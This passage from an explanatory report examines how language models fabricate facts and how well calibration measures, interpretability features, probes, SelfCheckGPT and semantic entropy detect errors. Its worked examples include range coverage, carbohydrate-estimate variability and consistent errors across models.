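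The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put all the counties in the right order. The probe's advantage averaged 0.16 for both Llama 3 8B and the 70-billion-parameter version. Letting a model reason before answering helped, but a probe on a comparable model without reasoning still did better.

This result doesn't establish that models store facts they can't retrieve, because rank correlation measures only whether the estimates are in the right order. It would still be perfect if every estimate were half the true value. The probe also learned from true figures for other counties, so it could have picked up, for example, that late mortgage payments are more common where incomes are low, and applied this to a county whose mortgage figures the model had never seen. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that models draw on a general understanding of US counties when the exact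 figure is missing.

The experiment therefore suggests a case between missing and unreached knowledge, in which the model may lack the exact figure and also fail to use related knowledge it has that would support a good estimate. This can't happen with an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. Calderon and colleagues' test of encoded facts is better evidence for stored facts because it required a model to complete a passage with the exact answer.

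### Ranges that are too narrow

An estimate is more useful with a range that shows how far off it might be. Coverage is the share of a model's stated ranges that contain the true value, so ranges given with 99% confidence should have 99% coverage. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test built from 1,000 Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is given as an exponent of ten, so the answer to the pennies question is 13, meaning about 10¹³.

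When several small models were asked for ranges with 99% confidence, the ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed that share. The table shows this for GPT-4o-mini, next to two figures explained below.

| Confidence requested | Coverage of written ranges | Coverage predicted by a 65% slice | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
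|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution of possible answers but uses only a random slice of it each time. If the slice holds a share β of the distribution, a range meant to have 99% coverage will have only 0.99 × β. With β at 65%, a 99% range covers 64% and a 90% range covers 59%, which would explain why the requested confidence level makes so little difference. These predictions are close to the results, but the theory is an assumption that happens to fit. A model that didn't really distinguish 90% from 99% would behave in much the same way.

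For the last column, the researchers instead had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single whole number and read the probability it gave each candidate. They then collected the most probable numbers until their combined probability passed the requested confidence. These ranges came much closer to their targets, so the model's probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote.

### Widening ranges with past misses

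A method called conformal adjustment corrects the ranges without changing the model. It uses a set of questions with known answers to find out how far the model's ranges tend to miss. For a range from L to U and a true value y, the miss is

s = max(L − y, y − U)

Suppose a model gives a range of 3 to 5, meaning 10³ to 10⁵. If the true value is 10⁷, the miss is 7 − 5 = 2. If it is 10⁴, the result is −1, because the true value is one order of magnitude inside the range.

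Now suppose that on nine such questions the misses, in order, are

−2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4

Only five of the nine ranges contain the true value, a coverage of 56%. To get a coverage of at least 80%, the method multiplies 0.8 by the number of questions plus one, which gives 8, and takes the eighth miss in the list. That miss is 2, so the method widens every new range by two powers of ten at each end. For example, a range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ becomes 10² to 10⁸.

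The wider range is more likely to contain the true answer but is much vaguer, since its top is now a million times its bottom instead of a hundred times. FermiEval therefore uses a score that adds the width of each range to a penalty for missing, with lower scores being better. At 99% confidence, missing by a power of ten adds 200 times as much to the score as widening the range by a power of ten. Conformal adjustment cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 238 to 109, and all the models reached almost exactly the requested coverage.

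The method guarantees coverage on average, provided that new questions resemble the old ones. Misses on Science Olympiad questions may be little help in judging a model's estimates of city populations. Nine questions are also too few for a 99% range, because the calculation would need the tenth miss in a list of nine. A 99% range takes at least 99 questions. The adjustment also widens every range by the same amount, so it doesn't show which estimates are bad.

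### One meal, hundreds of estimates

Setting the temperature to zero does not necessarily make a model's estimates more consistent. When Crane and colleagues repeated their questions about GDP growth, the answers for a given quarter had an average standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and 0.76 at zero.

Unstable estimates can be dangerous for people with diabetes, many of whom calculate their insulin dose from the carbohydrates in a meal. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* describes a 2026 experiment in which the diabetes website's author sent each of 13 food photographs to each of four models more than 500 times, at the lowest randomness setting available. The table gives the standard deviation for the median photograph, as a share of the average estimate, and the widest gap between two estimates of the same photograph. The gaps are converted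 from published insulin doses at one unit per 10 grams.

| Model | Typical variation | Widest gap for one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 136 g |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 166 g |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 162 g |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 429 g |

The widest gap came from a picture of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ran from 55 to 484 grams, a difference equivalent to about 43 units of insulin, which could be fatal. Such extremes are rare, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers tends to grow with the number of attempts, so typical variation is a better basis for comparing models. Still, a user who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is one of the extremes.

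Claude's estimates for a cheese sandwich were consistent but wrong. The sandwich contained 40 grams of carbohydrate, according to the bread's label, but Claude's 510 estimates were almost identical, at about 28 grams. Both Gemini models also averaged about 28, while GPT-5.4 averaged 74. Repeating the question would have exposed the unstable paella estimates but not Claude's error on the sandwich. The models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy for three models and practically not at all for Claude. The experiment used only 13 photographs, five of which had strong reference values, so it is better evidence about repeatability than about accuracy on meals in general.

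A different photograph of the same meal can change the estimate too. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, used pairs of photographs of 20 meals, which came from participants in earlier clinical trials. The two pictures of each meal differed in camera angle or in the arrangement of the dishes. The researchers sent each picture 60 times to GPT-4o and 60 times to GPT-5.1. They separated the two sources of variation with the formula

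average squared difference = (mean A − mean B)² + variance A + variance B

where A and B are the estimates from the two pictures. Suppose the estimates average 60 grams for one picture and 72 for the other, with standard deviations of 4 and 3. The average squared difference is 144 + 16 + 9 = 169, so two estimates typically differ by 13 grams. Someone who sent only the first picture, however often, would see the standard deviation of 4 and miss the 12-gram difference between the pictures.

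GPT-5.1's estimates varied more than those of the older GPT-4o, mainly because they changed more when the picture changed. For repeated requests with the same picture, the two models varied about equally. Both were most consistent when estimating energy. The researchers suggest that estimates of salt and fibre vary more because a photograph shows little sign of either, so the models have to rely on typical values. They recommend averaging over several requests and several pictures. This would make the estimates steadier but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers didn't compare them with the meals' true contents, and averaging wouldn't have corrected Claude's figure for the cheese sandwich.

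## Can a model tell when it does not know?

Training a model to abstain can work only if some signal separates the answers it knows from its guesses. Researchers look for that signal in the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model states in words, and its internal activity. Companies often withhold the token probabilities and internal activity of commercial models, so users can usually see only the stated confidence.

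### Calibration and separation

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with high confidence and five with low confidence.

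| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five confident answers | 90% | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.30 |
| Five doubtful answers | 30% | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.10 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. Putting all ten answers in one group would give an average confidence of 60%, an accuracy of 50% and an error of only 0.10, because the underconfidence in one half would partly cancel the overconfidence in the other. Figures from studies that group answers differently may therefore not be comparable.

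AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration error does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Pairing each of the five right answers above with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the lower in 4 and the same in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60. A model that stated 50% confidence for all ten answers would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.50.

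Yona, Geva and Matias argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) that poor separation of correct from wrong answers is the main reason fabrication persists. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut errors to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to discard about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

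### Token probabilities before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that the largest models gave to the lettered options closely matched how often those options were right. The letters were important because the probability of a written answer is split among its possible wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model was biased against choosing.

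"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested this on open questions by having a model write an answer, then asking it whether that answer was true or false and recording the probability it gave to "true". Answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. The method needed worked examples in the prompt, because without them the probabilities were mostly close to 50%.

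Post-training weakened this calibration, as seen in the GPT-4 results that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same problem in their assistant models, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it.

Later studies found a similar pattern. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B, adding up the probabilities of answers that meant the same thing. The base model and the version trained on example responses were better calibrated than the version trained further on preferred and rejected responses. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model to adjust GPT-4o's confidence, which reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

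The success of such simple corrections suggests that post-training distorts a model's confidence scores more than it destroys the information behind them. But lowering every score by a similar amount does little to show which answers are wrong.

### Confidence stated in words

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Some questions were spatial puzzles or calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

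Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 83% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.143, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. However, it could have achieved this by recognising that it is more reliable on calculations than on questions about kiosks. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often. Their confidence seems to have reflected the type of question more than their chance of being right.

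A model's stated confidence can also be close to its accuracy on one task and far from it on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models to read values from pictures of charts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of ChatGPT estimate its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and then try to resolve them.

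| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | 98% | 84% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Resolving conjectures | 62% | 10% |

Neither task tests memory, but the results suggest that a model that is well calibrated on one benchmark may not be well calibrated elsewhere.

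Models still have trouble abstaining when every option is wrong. In a test with legal questions, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna chose one of the listed rulings in 60% of the cases where none was correct. Its average stated confidence in those choices was 91%. Rejecting every answer with a confidence below 90% removed many of these errors, so the stated confidence was of some use, but finding a good threshold requires questions with known answers.

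*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) provides similar evidence. It had reasoning models answer a question and then gave them the chance to abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the models abstained more often when their first answer was wrong. But their reported confidence tracked their commitment to an answer more closely than its correctness.

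*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models reported before and after answering. On trivia questions, the confidence reported afterward was hardly better calibrated, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was slightly worse. We would expect this if the models were mostly judging the question rather than their answer.

### Asking a model whether it remembers

A more direct approach is to ask a model whether it remembers something. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) did this in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* with 1,300 yes-or-no questions from a betting site about events in 2023 and 2024, such as whether *Oppenheimer* would win the Oscar for Best Picture. They told each of four models to use its memory and list supporting details if it genuinely remembered the event. If it did not, it was to say that it did not recognise the event and not invent anything.

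| Model | Reported no memory of the outcome | Average score when it reported one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0.89 |

An answer scored 0 if its outcome was wrong, 0.5 if the outcome was correct but the details contained factual errors, and 1 if the outcome was correct and the details contained none. By this measure, the models' reports of remembering were mostly reliable. But about 70% of the questions had the same correct outcome, so a model that always gave that outcome, without details, would have scored about 0.7.

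The scores are also a poor measure of whether exact dates are correct, because the grading instructions counted a date as wrong only if it was off by months or years. One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but put the ceremony on September 22 instead of September 15, an error that would not have lowered the score.

False memories of similar past events were associated with worse predictions. For each question, Bhaskara and colleagues looked at how well a model remembered the ten most similar past events. Compared with a model that had partly correct memories of all ten, one with false memories of all ten would have an expected Brier score about 0.20 higher, and one with no memory of any would have a score about 0.07 higher. Gaps in training data could cause both the false memories and the poor predictions, so the study does not establish that one causes the other.

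### Features for familiar names

A model's internal activity may contain information about the accuracy of its answers that its stated confidence does not reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence almost regardless of whether they are right, and that the spread of their token probabilities is a better guide to correctness. It also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that models encode calibration and stated confidence in unrelated patterns of internal activity.

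Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for patterns that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down the model's internal state into a few active features from a very large set. Each feature is a pattern of numbers that tends to appear in a particular kind of text. They compared which features were active at the last token of known and unknown names. The features that distinguished the two most clearly were in the model's middle layers and did so for all four types of name. One was active for "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another for the invented "Wilson Brown" and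 "20 Angry Men".

The researchers artificially strengthened these features to test whether they affect the model's answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline to answer about a famous player. Removing the feature made the model decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously said it could not identify. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

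The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Some attention heads, which are parts of the model's attention layers, normally carry facts from the name to the position where the answer begins. When the researchers strengthened the feature, these heads attended less to the name.

### How a familiar name can lead to a fabrication

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model therefore answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan's sport, but declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features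 for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested detail is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined to answer when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. In the Karpathy case, some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer that question too.

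A birthday could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the training data contain many pages about a scientist's work but never mention the scientist's birthday:

1. The name activates the features for familiar people.
2. These features suppress the default refusal.
3. The question makes a date the likely form of answer.
4. With no stored date, the model picks one from a nearly flat distribution.

As a result, a model that correctly recognised the person gives a precise date. This may have happened with Kalai's birthday, although the evidence for the mechanism comes from a different model.

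The researchers caution that they have found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features by large amounts to get an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. They also leave open whether the model has any awareness of what it knows or only makes a plausible guess from how familiar the name is.

Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence for a signal that goes beyond names. In an assistant version of Gemma, one feature tended to differ in strength before right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature was active in phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". A signal with that AUROC would still miss many errors or flag many correct answers.

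### Probes for fabricated details

Researchers can train a probe to predict errors from a model's internal activity instead of interpreting individual features. The probe works like those that recover item counts, except that it converts the weighted total into a probability that a token is part of a fabrication.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes to detect hallucinated names, dates and citations. They had models write long answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not, and the researchers trained the probes on these labels. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so a detail's score is the highest score among its tokens.

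A simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. A version that also adjusted the model's own weights reached 0.90, while a method based on disagreement between repeated answers reached 0.71. The probes also did well on medical questions and detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only to detect fabricated details.

A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

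A probe with an AUROC of about 0.90 can still raise many false alarms when fabrications are uncommon. It might catch 80% of fabrications and wrongly flag 15% of true details. If 10 of the 100 details in an answer were fabricated, the probe would flag 8 of them along with 13 or 14 true ones. That could be accurate enough for choosing which details to look up, but not for deleting every flagged detail.

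Other probes have failed on unfamiliar material. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that all the detectors it tested did no better than chance on data unlike their training data. It recommends focusing on narrower kinds of fabrication and on specific stretches of text, as Obeso and colleagues did. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally transferred poorly between tasks, and concluded that models have no universal signal for truth.

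*HACK* (2025) reports a loss of less than 5% when a probe trained with one style of prompt was used with another. Changing the prompt style is a much easier test than changing the subject, so this result doesn't contradict the failures on new subjects.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty

Questions about obscure people are harder for every model, so a probe could predict errors fairly well by detecting obscurity, without detecting anything about what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues raised this problem in 2022, after training models to predict whether they could answer a question. The AUROC was 0.86 on trivia. When the researchers applied the same predictor to other tasks, the AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only about 0.61 for story completion and 0.62 for school mathematics.

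A model that predicts whether it will answer a question correctly may be judging only how hard the question is. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested this by comparing two models with similar abilities but different training data. If the predictions reflected only difficulty, they would be equally accurate for both models. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests a small amount of self-knowledge.

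More recent results are also mixed. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect fabrications in text written by other models, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the text itself. But *HACK* found that probes worked better when trained on a model's own errors than on a general set, so part of the signal seems to be specific to the model.

A signal that mostly tracks how hard a question is can still reduce fabrication. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to abstain when it lacked the answer. This reduced confident errors and left accuracy on questions it knew about the same. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% also shows that a strong model can avoid most wrong answers, though perhaps by withholding many correct ones.

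Yona and colleagues suggest that a model's wording should reflect its own uncertainty, which is a more modest goal than detecting every error. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might give a different one. Under this standard, a model that gave the same wrong date every time should still express confidence in it.

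## Does disagreement between answers reveal fabrication?

A user who can't see a model's token probabilities can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If the model has learned a fact, the correct answer should have a high probability and appear nearly every time. But the answer should keep changing if the model is picking from a flat distribution, as it might when asked for an obscure person's birthday. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, two well-known methods for detecting fabrication, are based on this idea.

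### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. For each passage, they generated 20 more from the same prompt at a temperature of 1, then checked every sentence of the original against them. In the most accurate version, they ask a language model whether each new passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If the original passage says that a footballer was born in 1931 and 14 of the 20 new passages don't support this, the score is 0.7, which suggests a fabrication. The method needs no database or access to token probabilities, so it works on commercial models.

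Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 original sentences. The researchers scored each detector by average precision, which is the share of flagged sentences that contain errors, averaged over all thresholds. Flagging sentences at random would score 73, while GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88 and SelfCheckGPT scored 93. When SelfCheckGPT used four new passages instead of 20, the correlation between its scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Current models make such mistakes less often, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

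### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording without differing in content, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured how widely answers spread over different meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
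2. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.
3. The software calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread.

In the version that needs no token probabilities, the formula is

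semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model dates a bridge to 1931 six times, to 1913 three times and to 1921 once. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A developer can set an entropy threshold above which the system warns the user or abstains.

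Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

They also applied the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. Software split each biography into claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. The entropy across these answers and the original claim identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

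### Later tests

Replications have produced lower scores. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which also used ten samples per question, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Mistral 7B. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models. The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors, averaged over eight sets of questions. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were under the model.

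| Detector | Extra answers needed | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 5 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | None | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Confidence stated in words | None | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

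For these models, perplexity was a better guide than either method that compares answers, and it needed only one answer. Semantic entropy may have done worse than in earlier tests because the researchers drew five samples instead of ten. Five answers can divide into groups in only seven ways, compared with 42 for ten answers, so the score is coarser. Some of the questions were multiple-choice or came with a passage containing the answer, so they didn't test memory alone.

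The probe in the last row is a variant that takes less computation. Kossen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal state during a single answer. It did about as well as semantic entropy or better on all four models, but it requires training and access to the model's internal activity.

Detectors can also combine disagreement with other signals. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.60, while the best run of a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.82.

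### How grading can flatter a detector

A detector's score also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of the model's six words matches, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.29. This is below the common threshold of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as wrong.

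*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains how such mistakes favour some detectors. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to look less certain. If the grader also marks long answers wrong too often, a detector that responds only to length will seem to detect errors. The researchers proved that any bias shared by the detector and the grader distorts AUROC, whereas unrelated grading mistakes only add noise. In their tests, answer length alone was competitive as a detector under word-overlap grading but came last when language models did the grading.

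*The Illusion of Progress* found that perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on one set of questions fell from 0.852 when ROUGE-L graded the answers to 0.584 when a language model did. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy's AUROC changed less, falling from 0.78 to 0.71 on average for Mistral and rising slightly for Llama. The bias from ROUGE-L grading is therefore unlikely to explain most of semantic entropy's success in its original evaluation.

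### When two numbers count as the same answer

Grouping by meaning is harder for numbers. An answer of 3,950 implies "about 4,000", but "about 4,000" does not imply 3,950, so a strict test puts the two in different groups. Farquhar and colleagues encountered this problem with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the software treated these compatible answers as different and wrongly flagged a fabrication.

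Whether 3,950 and "about 4,000" should match depends on the precision the question calls for. They agree as estimates of a village's population but not as census figures. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) requires a numerical answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k", "115k" is right and "113k" is wrong. Under this rule, 3,950 is correct when the reference is 4,000 to one significant figure, but 4,000 is wrong when the reference is 3,950. A detector has no reference answer, so its developer has to choose the precision in advance.

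When numbers within a fixed tolerance count as the same answer, semantic entropy can depend on the order of the answers, because each new answer is compared only with the first in a group. Suppose the tolerance is 50 and a model answers 3,900, 3,950 and 4,000. If 3,950 comes first, all three form one group and the entropy is 0. If 3,900 comes first, 4,000 starts a new group and the entropy is 0.64.

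For estimates, the numerical spread, such as the standard deviation, is a better measure than semantic entropy. If ten estimates of the number of dentists in a city run from 410 to 455 in steps of five, every estimate is different, so the semantic entropy is 2.30. Ten different estimates running from 50 to 5,000 would have the same entropy, although the first set is far more useful.

Grouping answers works better than taking their standard deviation for birthdays and other remembered figures, where a near miss is still wrong. It also works better when a question has several meanings. A model that answers both 700 and 27 when asked about Indonesia's languages may be counting two different things, which the standard deviation would not show.

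### Errors that a model repeats

The main objection to all these methods is that they miss consistent errors. Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and designed their method only for errors that vary arbitrarily, which they call confabulations. Their tests also counted consistent errors, so they infer from the AUROC of 0.79 that arbitrary errors made up much of the total.

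Tan and colleagues measured how the number of consistent errors changes with model size, using nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer at temperature zero, they drew 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5, and they called the error consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes.

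How many errors count as consistent depends on the test. A wrong answer that a model gives 95% of the time would appear in all 15 extra samples only 46% of the time, and a higher temperature would make fewer errors count as consistent. Still, IBM's experiment with repeated questions found a similar pattern. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3.3 70B made more consistent errors than the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

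Newer models repeat many of their mistakes too. In the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 came up twice and so passed, as did about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these errors would probably have changed on a third or fourth attempt, so the figures are upper estimates of the share of errors that are consistent.

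In the tests by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were consistent. Much of this gap arises because the researchers selected the consistent errors for their lack of variation. A score below 0.5 means the wrong answers tended to vary less than the right ones.

Consistent errors seem to be harder to detect even with methods that don't compare answers. When the researchers asked a model whether its own answer was true, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors and from 0.53 to 0.75 for consistent ones. However, a probe trained on similar questions still scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on consistent errors.

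The type of question also affects how well detection works. Ganesh and colleagues compared four detection scores, one modelled on SelfCheckGPT, across 16 older models and three sets of questions. The average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. None of the four scores separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where most errors were stable.

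On medical questions, where the models guessed more often, three of the four scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that these techniques detect consistency rather than correctness is therefore too strong for those questions, because a test of consistency also partly tests correctness when errors are mostly random.

### Whether a second model helps

Comparing two models' answers could expose an error that one of them always repeats, because the other may have learned different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B consistently got wrong. They then added a probe that used a second model's internal activity to assess Qwen's answers, and did the same for three other models. This raised the AUROC for consistent errors on an unfamiliar set of questions from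 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

Models may still fail on many of the same questions. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, had 17 models answer 827 questions in Arabic and had people check the answers. For each pair of models, they calculated

overlap = questions on which both models fabricated ÷ questions on which at least one did

The overlap was 69.8% for two Qwen models, 65.8% for two DeepSeek models and 61.6% for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two Claude models had fabrication rates of 33% and 36%, so their overlap means that Sonnet fabricated on about 79% of the questions on which Opus did. If their failures had been independent, the overlap would have been about 21%. A second model from the same family is therefore a poor independent check.

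GPT-5's overlap with most other models was below 35%, but this doesn't necessarily make it an independent check either. GPT-5 fabricated on 25% of the questions and the Arabic model Noon on 85%. Even if Noon had fabricated on every question that GPT-5 did, their overlap would have been only 30%.

These results probably overstate how often models fail together on ordinary questions. Alansari and Luqman discarded questions from their first collection if fewer than three models fabricated an answer, and then wrote 500 more that resembled the difficult ones. The overlap also counts every question that both models got wrong, even if their answers differed. If two models give different wrong birthdays for the same person, both count as failures, but their disagreement would still be a warning to the user. The 9.6% figure is therefore more relevant to detection, although it comes from a single pair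 of older models.

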